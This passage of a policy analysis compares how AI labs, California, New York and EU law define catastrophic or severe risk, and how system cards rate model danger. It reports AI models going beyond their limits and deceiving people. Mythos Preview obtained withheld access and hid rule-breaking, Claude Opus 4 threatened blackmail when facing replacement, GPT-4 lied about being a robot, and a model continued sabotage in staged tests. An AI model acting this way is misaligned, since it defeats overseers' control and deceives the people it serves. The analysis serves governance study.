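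Anthropic changed only the name of another threshold. Version 3.0 calls it "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", and Anthropic kept that heading in April 2026. By July the heading was "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The description still covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage making a later global catastrophe much more likely, for instance by tampering with the training of their successors. A system can meet this description even if it behaves perfectly, because the description concerns what the system could do if anyone directed it towards sabotage. Someone counting the word "misaligned" would therefore mistake the new heading for a new concern.

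The two remaining thresholds in version 3.4 are for known chemical and biological weapons and for automated research. A model would cross the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research doubled the pace of AI progress. Cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons have no threshold of their own.

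### OpenAI: from catastrophic risk to severe harm

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, used the same dollar figure as Anthropic's policy from three months earlier, but referred to death or severe harm to "many" people instead of thousands of deaths. Its definition expressly included existential risk and had no causal condition. The framework tracked four risk categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy.

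In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this definition with one of "severe harm", which no longer mentions existential risk. The numerical threshold for severe harm is about the same as Anthropic's 2023 threshold for "catastrophic risk", although the term sounds milder.

OpenAI's newer definition of severe harm still covers extinction, since it includes events that kill thousands of people, but it no longer indicates that OpenAI was considering humanity's survival.

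OpenAI also set five conditions for tracking a danger closely. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible in 2021, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. The last condition partly keeps Bostrom's idea of permanence, since a harm can qualify because nobody could undo it. But a sudden disaster also qualifies even if people recover from it, while a slow one that governments could still reverse does not.

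In 2025, OpenAI reduced its tracked categories to three: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of research topics, along with several parts of the old autonomy category, including autonomous replication and a model's ability to undermine safeguards. Persuasion was now on neither list. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

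OpenAI's two thresholds, High and Critical, both concern severe harm, although their names suggest two sizes of disaster. According to the passages METR reproduces, a High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical one opens a route "with no ready precedent". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

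### Google DeepMind: severe harm from the start

Google DeepMind began using "severe harm" in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eleven months before OpenAI adopted the term. Versions 1.0 to 3.0 do not attach a number of deaths or a sum of money to it. According to version 3.0, as quoted by METR, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for each. Version 3.0 calls the resulting thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

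The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. In February 2025 the company widened biosecurity to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and removed autonomy as a separate category. It also added deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. In version 3.0, from September 2025, it adopted the broader heading "misalignment" and added harmful manipulation.

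Google DeepMind's misalignment levels are closely related to its old autonomy category but concern a different ability. In 2024, the autonomy category covered whether a model could acquire resources and keep copies of itself running on rented computers. From 2025, the misalignment levels covered whether a model could reason well enough about its own situation to undermine human control, which it might do without leaving its developer's servers.

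Google DeepMind's harmful manipulation category is likewise narrower than the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped. OpenAI's category covered a model's power to change what people believe or do. Google DeepMind's threshold requires that someone could misuse a model to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and that this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. A chatbot that was unusually good at selling expensive consumer goods would have been relevant only to OpenAI's category.

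### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

xAI is the only one of these four companies to give figures. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 focuses on requests that pose a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. It calls these "catastrophic malicious use events". They can be a small fraction of the size of OpenAI's severe harm. xAI treats loss of control separately and does not apply the figures to it.

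Meta's 2025 framework has the strictest causal condition. A model reaches the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" one of the threat scenarios that Meta thinks could produce a catastrophic outcome. If an attacker could carry out the same plan with another tool, the model would not reach that level, however useful.

Microsoft grades capabilities as low, medium, high or critical by describing whom a model could help and how much. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft argues that these qualitative descriptions are more flexible while risk assessment methods are still developing. Amazon refers to "severe public safety risks" from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

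### The laws of California, New York and the European Union

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, has the most detailed definition. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy or damage more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

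- given expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or committed acts without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done them
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The law excludes harm from information that was already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. It also exempts lawful activity by the federal government.

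An analysis for the California Assembly from earlier in 2025 describes a draft with a threshold of more than 100 deaths. Legislators then lowered that number to 50 but left the financial threshold unchanged. An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the term "critical harm" instead of "catastrophic risk." It set its financial threshold at $500 million and did not use the 50-death threshold.

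New York legislators also used the term "critical harm" at first. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act they passed in June 2025 defined it as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model caused or materially enabled. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The amended Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the term "catastrophic risk" and California's figures. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out its law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

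The EU's AI Act, by contrast, gives no number for systemic risk. In July 2025 the European Commission published the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Signatories must assess four systemic risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

Companies that sign the EU's Code must set risk tiers, but they choose where each tier begins. Under the requirement, which METR reproduces, the tiers must be measurable, be defined by what a model can do, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

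The terms "systemic" and "catastrophic" can overlap in practice. METR (2025) based its sample framework for an imaginary developer mainly on the Code, but described the framework's purpose as addressing "potential catastrophic risks".

### The definitions side by side

The last column of the table applies each definition to an incident with 200 deaths and $5 billion of damage.

| Text | Term | Harm named | Causal condition | 200 deaths and $5 billion |
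|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | Catastrophic risk | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Direct, and impossible without the model | Well below the examples |
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Catastrophic harm | No definition | Weapons threshold compares the model with 2023 resources | Unclear |
| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | Catastrophic risk | For example, existential threats or global destabilization | None in the definition | Far below the examples |
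| OpenAI Preparedness Framework (2023) | Catastrophic risk | Many people dead or severely harmed, or hundreds of billions of dollars; includes existential risk | None in the definition | Arguably included, because of the deaths |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework (2025) | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Tracked harms must be new since 2021 | Below, unless thousands more suffer grave injuries |
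| Google DeepMind 1.0 to 3.0 (2024–25) | Severe harm | No figure | In 3.0, weapons threshold compares the model with a world without generative AI | Unclear |
| Meta (2025) | Catastrophic outcome | No figure | Model must "uniquely enable" the threat | Unclear |
| xAI (2025) | Catastrophic malicious use event | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure | Included, if the cause fits |
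| Microsoft (2025) | High or critical risk | No figure | Model must give an attacker meaningful extra ability | Unclear |
| Amazon (2025) | Severe public safety risk | No figure | Weapons help must go beyond public research and tools | Unclear |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property, in one incident | Model contributes materially through listed conduct | Included, if the conduct is on the list |
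| New York, RAISE Act as passed (2025) | Critical harm | At least 100 dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion | Developer's model causes or materially enables it | Included, if the cause fits |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Systemic risk | No figure | Risk must stem from the most advanced models' capabilities | Depends on its reach and effects |

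Suppose a cyberattack on a regional power grid kills 200 people and causes $5 billion in property damage. That is four times California's threshold for deaths and five times its threshold for property damage. The same attack falls far short of the thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which are "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars. Even if those terms mean only 2,000 people and $200 billion, the attack reaches a tenth of the first figure and a fortieth of the second.

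Whether the attack counts under California's law also depends on who carried it out. The law covers cyberattacks only when they lack meaningful human oversight, so the attack would count if an AI agent chose the target and broke in without supervision, but probably not if a criminal gang directed the model at every step. If the gang had instead used the model's expert help to make a chemical weapon and killed the same 200 people, the incident would count no matter how closely the gang had supervised the model.

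Labs apply their thresholds to what a model could do, so the label given to an incident doesn't settle how to classify the model involved. A toll of 200 deaths may understate the model's abilities if, for example, the attackers picked a small grid or engineers restored power early. An incident below OpenAI's threshold could therefore reveal a model whose abilities are above it. An incident could also exceed the threshold when the model involved was ordinary, if the attack went unexpectedly badly for the victims.

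The EU AI Act has a separate term, "serious incident", for events that have already happened. One death can qualify if it results from an AI system's malfunction, whether or not the wider risk is systemic. California requires developers to report a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" if it causes even one death or bodily injury. The 200-death attack could easily trigger reporting duties in both places, even if lawyers disagreed about whether it was catastrophic or systemic.

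### Would it have happened anyway?

Any condition like Anthropic's "wouldn't have occurred without it" causes a problem once several companies sell similar models. An attacker whom one lab turned away could go to another, so each lab could argue that its own model made no difference, and no lab would be responsible for the attack.

These texts mostly compare a model with a world that lacks its rivals. In 2023 Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the comparison, writing that a catastrophic risk from those models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours" to pose one. A year later it compared its models' help with weapons to the online resources of 2023. OpenAI's baseline for biological threats is the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. California's law does much the same by disregarding information available only from other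 AI models.

The choice of baseline matters more each year as capable models spread. Each new model would look less dangerous compared with what is available today, and more dangerous compared with what was available in 2021. The 2021 baseline is better for measuring how much AI as a whole has added to the danger, but less useful to a lab deciding whether withholding one particular model would prevent any harm.

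Although Anthropic's definition no longer includes the causal condition, the company can still consider something similar when deciding what to do. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must report the absolute level of risk, but it may defend going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. If that argument plays a major part in a decision, Anthropic's board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the report.

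### Have the labs taken over the legal terms?

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to adopt legal definitions of risk. Its threshold of 50 deaths for severe harm follows California's figure. Its broad description of loss of control takes the inability to direct a model from the EU's Code and the list of crimes from California's law. The description covers such small events because the list only determines what kind of conduct qualifies, and California applies its threshold of 50 casualties separately.

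Anthropic has kept the legal vocabulary out of its main policy. It leaves the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 to separate compliance documents, as it explains in the footnote with the "plain meaning" definition. One of these documents, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covers cyberattacks, CBRN threats, "AI sabotage" and loss of control. All but "sabotage", which is Anthropic's own word, correspond closely to the conduct listed in SB 53.

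Anthropic's compliance framework includes cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, but version 3.4 of its main policy has no separate threshold for either. Comparing only the main policies would therefore be misleading, because Anthropic could appear to have stopped worrying about these risks.

Anthropic does use California's figures in its draft federal bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported in October that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage.

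In California, the figures determine which risks a company must plan for, so a lower figure requires more planning, whereas in that draft bill they limited when officials could intervene. The word "imminent" limited intervention further. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, AI safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it.

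The law may also explain why persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped, came back under the name harmful manipulation. The EU's Code listed harmful manipulation in July 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for it that September, and OpenAI covered it in its governance framework in May 2026. The law is the most likely reason for OpenAI, since the company wrote that framework to comply with it. The case is weaker for Google DeepMind, whose researchers were studying manipulation before the Code existed.

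### What numbers gain and lose

A numerical threshold lets outsiders check whether an event qualifies. An attack that killed 200 people would exceed xAI's threshold, but Google DeepMind's framework gives no number for deciding whether it was "severe". Numbers also let readers compare documents that use different terms. Without them, OpenAI's change from "catastrophic" to "severe" would look like a move to smaller harms.

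But a death toll measures only how bad an event would be. A lab also needs to know how likely it is, and neither California's "foreseeable and material" nor any lab's definition in the table gives a probability. *Responsible Scaling*, a critique of Anthropic's first policy by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that thresholds should state one. A model met Anthropic's original test for autonomous replication if it succeeded at least one time in ten on half of a set of tasks. The paper objects that this test is hard to translate into a risk to society. Its example of a better threshold is a 0.01% chance of a biological catastrophe that would have been impossible without AI.

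A threshold like that would make it much clearer what a company is willing to accept, but it would be very hard to test. AI has not yet caused a biological catastrophe, so there is no record for calculating the chance of one, and two competent teams could easily arrive at estimates a hundred times apart. Anyone could run Anthropic's replication test, by contrast, but nobody could say how many lives were at stake. Most frameworks rely on capability tests because capability is easier to test than the chance of a catastrophe, and they treat the size of the disaster as secondary.

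California's law sets a single threshold for catastrophic risk, which groups together harms of very different sizes. The NotPetya attack of 2017, in which Russian military hackers crippled companies around the world with malicious software, cost roughly $10 billion by the White House's estimate. If an AI agent did the same today without supervision, it could be catastrophic under the law even if nobody died, although lawyers might dispute how much of the cost was damage to property. The death of everyone on Earth would be catastrophic under the same clause. Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as an incident with 51 deaths, but the definition has no levels between the two.

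A law that requires companies to plan and report can reasonably set one low threshold, because it doesn't need to rank disasters. But the term "catastrophic risk" can mislead people who read it as a measure of how afraid a company is. At Anthropic, it may refer to a crime with 51 victims in the compliance framework and to the end of humanity in the main policy.

Some harms fall outside the numerical thresholds. California's law requires the harm to come from a single incident, so it would exclude 500 deaths if a model contributed to each one in an unrelated incident. A gradual transfer of decisions from people to AI systems might never produce an incident to count. Anthropic's first definition excluded slow social change outright, and OpenAI's 2025 conditions exclude it as long as someone could still remedy it.

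A company could solve part of the problem by adding a second, much higher threshold. Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 comes closest to such a threshold in these texts. It separates disasters that kill millions from those that kill thousands, but it applies only to new chemical and biological weapons.

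## How do system cards describe the danger of a particular model?

A safety framework sets capability thresholds in advance, and the lab uses a system card to say whether a particular model has reached them. The lab tests the model, compares the results with a threshold, assigns a rating and summarizes the danger in a sentence. That summary depends more on judgment than the test scores do.

### From a test score to a sentence

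Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, contains a clear example. Anthropic ran three automated tests that bear on its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons:

- On two long tasks about obtaining a virus, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable.
- On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221.
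- On a DNA design test, it met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, which is below even the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern.

Anthropic also asked specialists to work with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. No specialist has yet rated any Claude model as equal to a world-leading expert.

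Anthropic concluded from this mixed evidence only that the model's abilities "may cross" the threshold. It then assumed they did and applied the matching safeguards. With those safeguards in place, it judged the catastrophic risk in this category to be "low, but still not negligible".

Scores such as 0.87 measure ability, while the "low" rating also depends on how well the safeguards work, and no formula converts one into the other. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview called the same kind of risk "very low but not negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's review of all its models, links the later, worse rating to a gap in Anthropic's filters that the company had overlooked for eleven months. That explanation concerns the safeguards rather than a model's knowledge of biology.

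OpenAI rates models before safeguards are applied, while Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains afterward. The same model could therefore correctly be rated Critical under OpenAI's system and low-risk under Anthropic's.

### GPT-4 in 2023

OpenAI had no safety framework when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, so its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) does not rate the model against one. OpenAI wrote that more powerful models often develop new abilities, and that one of the most concerning was a tendency to gather power and resources ("power-seeking").

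OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was "ineffective at autonomously replicating, acquiring resources, and avoiding being shut down". This finding came from tests of early versions of the model by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR. OpenAI called the assessment preliminary because the testers had not tried the final version and could not train the model further for the task.

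In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI reported that access to the model alone was "an insufficient condition for proliferation" of weapons, although the model could shorten the time someone spent on research. The card's findings about GPT-4 were mostly reassuring, and its gravest language was about what later models might do.

### The precautionary ratings of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections against weapons misuse than it had used before, and called the step "precautionary and provisional". Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the company's weapons threshold, but wrote that "clearly ruling out" the danger was no longer possible, although it had been for every earlier model. In one trial, people with the model's help produced plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people with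 only the internet.

OpenAI reasoned similarly about GPT-5 in August. It treated the model's reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry, but said it did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" cause severe biological harm. It, too, called its approach precautionary.

Google was slower to publish. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a card, in apparent violation of promises to the US government and at an international summit. By July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had compared seven companies' tests in *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It rated the detail of the weapons tests as high for Claude Opus 4 and moderate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found no such tests for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

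In November, Google published a separate report that applied its safety framework to Gemini 3 Pro and concluded that the model had reached none of the framework's critical levels. Google described its approach to misalignment as "exploratory", which suggests that it had less confidence in its misalignment tests than in its tests for weapons or hacking.

### Firmer findings in 2026

In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released, by a significant margin, but also believed that it probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released".

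The company compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the skilled guide for harder climbs. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, and people give it more freedom and watch it less closely.

The evidence included a few dozen significant incidents during Anthropic's own use of the model, nearly all with early versions. The model took reckless shortcuts to finish difficult tasks, sometimes obtained access that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and in rare cases tried to conceal what it had done. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its assigned tasks by unwanted means and that it had no hidden goal.

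The Institute for Security and Technology objects to the comparison with a mountain guide in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A climber can choose to avoid the mountain, but the institute sees the public as more like passengers on a plane that AI is already helping to fly. This is a fair point about who bears the risk, but it doesn't challenge Anthropic's explanation of why the risk rose.

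OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can discover unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The rating is a finding about what the model can do, and OpenAI no longer called it precautionary. In the system card, OpenAI (2026) also described Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

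Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro received a milder cybersecurity assessment. The model reached Google's alert threshold, which serves as an early warning, but not the critical level above it, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment was still "low", and he also agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel biological weapons. In a related exercise, graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report in the exercise has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle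 yet pervasive failures of judgment".

Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's conclusion about automated AI research, for which the threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. Days before his review, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate is too uncertain to show whether the factor is above 2, so Anthropic and Mowshowitz could reach opposite conclusions from similar evidence.

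### What the words of uncertainty commit a lab to

When a lab writes that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, it means that its evidence does not settle whether the model has that capability. The model may be close to the threshold, or the tests may be too weak to tell. The lab's safety framework determines how it must respond. The policy that applied to Claude Opus 4 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless the company could show otherwise, so failing to rule out a capability led directly to stronger safeguards.

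OpenAI used the phrase as an early warning in August 2026, when it announced that test results and expert assessments had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. According to a later OpenAI update on Astra, a model rated Critical must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. By the release in September, OpenAI had concluded that the model met this threshold.

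A lab that calls its safeguards "precautionary" commits to them without claiming that the model is dangerous, and it remains free to remove them if better tests are reassuring. By 2026 Anthropic had adopted similar wording for known weapons, writing that it had "conservatively treated" its recent models as having the capability.

In biology, Anthropic resolved its doubts by assuming the worse answer, but it was less cautious about harmful manipulation. In a test of online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated targets instead of real people.

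"Very low" is a judgment about the chance of a catastrophe, which no test measures directly. To reach this judgment, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview separately estimates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to get past monitoring and security. It then considers six routes to catastrophe, such as the model doing safety research badly on purpose or tampering with the training data of later models.

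Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its overall rating on a series of smaller graded claims. Anthropic considered it "very unlikely" that its models had a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. If they did, it thought catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who sees only the overall "low" rating can't tell that the second claim is much weaker than the first.

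The table shows how Anthropic has rated the danger that a model might act against its developer or users. The first rating appeared in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), and Anthropic used almost the same words about Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

| Date | Model | Name of the danger | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Sabotage risk | Very low, but not completely negligible |
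| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Early-stage misalignment risk | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Alignment risk | Low, corrected to very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and others | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Low |
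| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Misalignment risk | Low |

The June entry shows the risk of reading too much into one word, because the label for Fable 5 changed twice in about ten weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model first gave a rating of "low", and a correction dated June 25 changed this to "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated "very low" for Fable 5 in July. Three weeks later, the company's August review raised its rating for misalignment to "low".

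Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the August change as a rise in risk and noted that Anthropic had cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic itself said it raised the rating because the incidents had made it less certain, although it believed its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation". It gave no probability for either label in that explanation.

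System cards can be more informative when they compare a model with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 puts the alignment risk at "very low", "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Outsiders can't check whether a risk is very low, but they can compare how often two models misbehave in the same test. Anthropic also wrote that it held its conclusion about Mythos Preview and automated research "with less confidence than for any prior model". The rating had not changed, so this phrase was the only sign that the evidence behind it had become weaker.

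### Names for a model that acts against people

System cards have mostly described "power-seeking" as a possible future danger. The GPT-4 card did so, and the tests it reported found little sign of the necessary abilities. In 2026 Anthropic still listed power-seeking, along with deceptive alignment, as a possible source of misalignment. The company checked Mythos Preview's training tasks for any that might reward seeking power, and none scored highly.

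"Deception" describes behavior that testers have observed, but that behavior varies widely in seriousness. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 told a human worker that it had a vision impairment when the worker asked whether it was a robot. In 2025 OpenAI flagged about 2.1 percent of responses from GPT-5's reasoning version as deceptive, compared with 4.8 percent for its predecessor, o3. Many such cases are mundane, such as a model claiming to have finished work it had not done.

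Anthropic's 2026 examples are more serious. In fewer than 0.001 percent of interactions, early versions of Mythos Preview broke rules and then tried to hide it. Researchers found patterns associated with concealment in the model's internal activity during these episodes, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous. Anthropic found no clear cases of this in the final version.

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report used "sabotage risk" as shorthand for "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". The term began as a forecast, since no such outcome had occurred. However, testers have observed something like sabotage in staged conditions. When given a record in which it appeared to have already begun undermining safeguards, Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue undermining them.

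A staged result falls between an observation and a forecast because it records real behavior in an invented situation. The best-known example comes from the Claude Opus 4 card. Testers placed the model in a fictional company that planned to replace it, and let it discover an engineer's affair. In most runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic later concluded that the model had learned this behavior from its initial training text and that subsequent training had not suppressed it enough.

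Between the February and August editions of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic changed "sabotage" to "misalignment" in the headings, as it did in its policy. The new term is broader, since a model can be misaligned without trying to harm anyone. It covers both the "known misalignment" Anthropic has observed and severe hidden misalignment, which it has not observed.

Anthropic also uses a plainer word, "reckless", for a model that ignores common sense or explicit safety limits while pursuing a task. It says it generally doesn't use the word to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning. "Reckless" fits the observed incidents better than "sabotage", because in most of them the model seems to have pursued a user's task too zealously.

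"Loss of control" refers to an outcome. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) lists loss of control and malicious use as the two main categories of risk, and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) keeps both headings. xAI measures the model's behavior under these headings, so a chapter on loss of control may not include a case in which anyone lost control. In discussing incidents involving Mythos Preview, the Institute for Security and Technology similarly uses the term for what the model might lead to, although Anthropic presented the same incidents as recklessness.

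### Louder language or more capable models?

System cards from 2026 are more alarming than those from 2023, but the labs' general fears have changed less than their findings about particular models. In the 2023 GPT-4 card, OpenAI worried about "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards". In 2026, Anthropic called it "alarming" that the world was moving rapidly towards superhuman systems without stronger ways to ensure safety across the industry. Anthropic's statement is more urgent, but both are concerns about the industry rather than findings about a model.

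One way to separate the two explanations is to check whether newer models cross a threshold whose wording hasn't changed. OpenAI had written its two conditions for Critical cyber capability by April 2025. Under the same framework, it rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and then GPT-6 Astra as Critical. Greater capability best explains the change, unless OpenAI had started to apply the conditions more loosely.

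It also helps to compare descriptions of the same model over time. Fable 5's rating rose in August although the model had not changed, so greater capability can't explain the increase. The increase wasn't merely a change of vocabulary either, because Anthropic had learned from incidents that its tests might miss something. New information is therefore a third explanation, and a reader who overlooks it will misclassify the most important change in the table.

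In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic rated the model's risk higher than that of Opus 4.6, even though behavior related to deception had fallen by more than half in the company's tests. The card's language therefore did not simply follow the amount of bad behavior. Anthropic attributed the higher risk to the model's greater abilities and to the new uses people found for it.

Some of the alarming material in newer system cards is there because labs look harder for it. The GPT-4 card has about 60 pages and the Mythos Preview card about 245. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a new method to look for signs that the model privately suspected it was being tested, and found them in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main set of behavioral tests. Anthropic had not applied the method to earlier models, so the figure can't show whether this has become more common.

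Revised thresholds can hide a change as easily as exaggerate one. In April, Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading of its threshold for novel weapons, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to the expert teams it described. Anthropic judged that this reading missed the danger it had in mind, and later rewrote the threshold to depend on whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. The April and September cards both conclude that the model falls short of the threshold, but they use different versions of it.

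A better test would run old and new models through the same tasks, then rate them all under both the old and new thresholds. Readers who didn't know the dates could separately judge how alarming the system cards' passages sound. If scores rose while similar results still received similar descriptions, greater capability would be the main cause. If two models with the same results received different descriptions, the labs' language or standard of caution would have changed.

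This is becoming harder because many tests are now too easy for the best models. Anthropic no longer runs its older automated tests of research ability, since recent models have beaten the highest human scores on many of them. It relies more on trends and on its staff's experience of working with a model. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of eight release documents, says that a company may never share its most important evidence with outsiders. For biology and cybersecurity, scores and fixed thresholds still support the view that ratings changed mainly because models became more capable. For misalignment, outsiders depend much more on the lab's own account of why its rating changed.

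## What do the labs tell governments and investors?

Governments can regulate the labs and shareholders can sue them, so the labs choose their words carefully with both. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for powerful AI projects. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House 15 pages of proposals that did not use the words "catastrophic" or "existential". In October 2026 Anthropic used both words in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors.

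### Testimony and comments in 2023

Altman testified on May 16, 2023, before a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read him the line from his 2015 blog about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, objected that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He added that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

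Six days later he and two colleagues wrote of "existential risk" on OpenAI's website, and on May 30 he signed the statement on extinction. His beliefs are unlikely to have changed in those two weeks, so the setting probably explains the difference. He was answering aloud, and Blumenthal had already steered him towards the subject of employment.

Altman's proposals were more drastic than his language. He asked for an agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards that included tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape.

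In June 2023 Anthropic wrote to the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which was considering how to hold AI developers accountable. It recommended that developers tell the government about large training runs in advance, and that outsiders try to break models before their release. In July Dario Amodei told Blumenthal's subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks, which he called a grave threat to national security. So the labs were already describing catastrophic risk in security terms a year and a half before Donald Trump returned to office.

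### The submissions of March 2025

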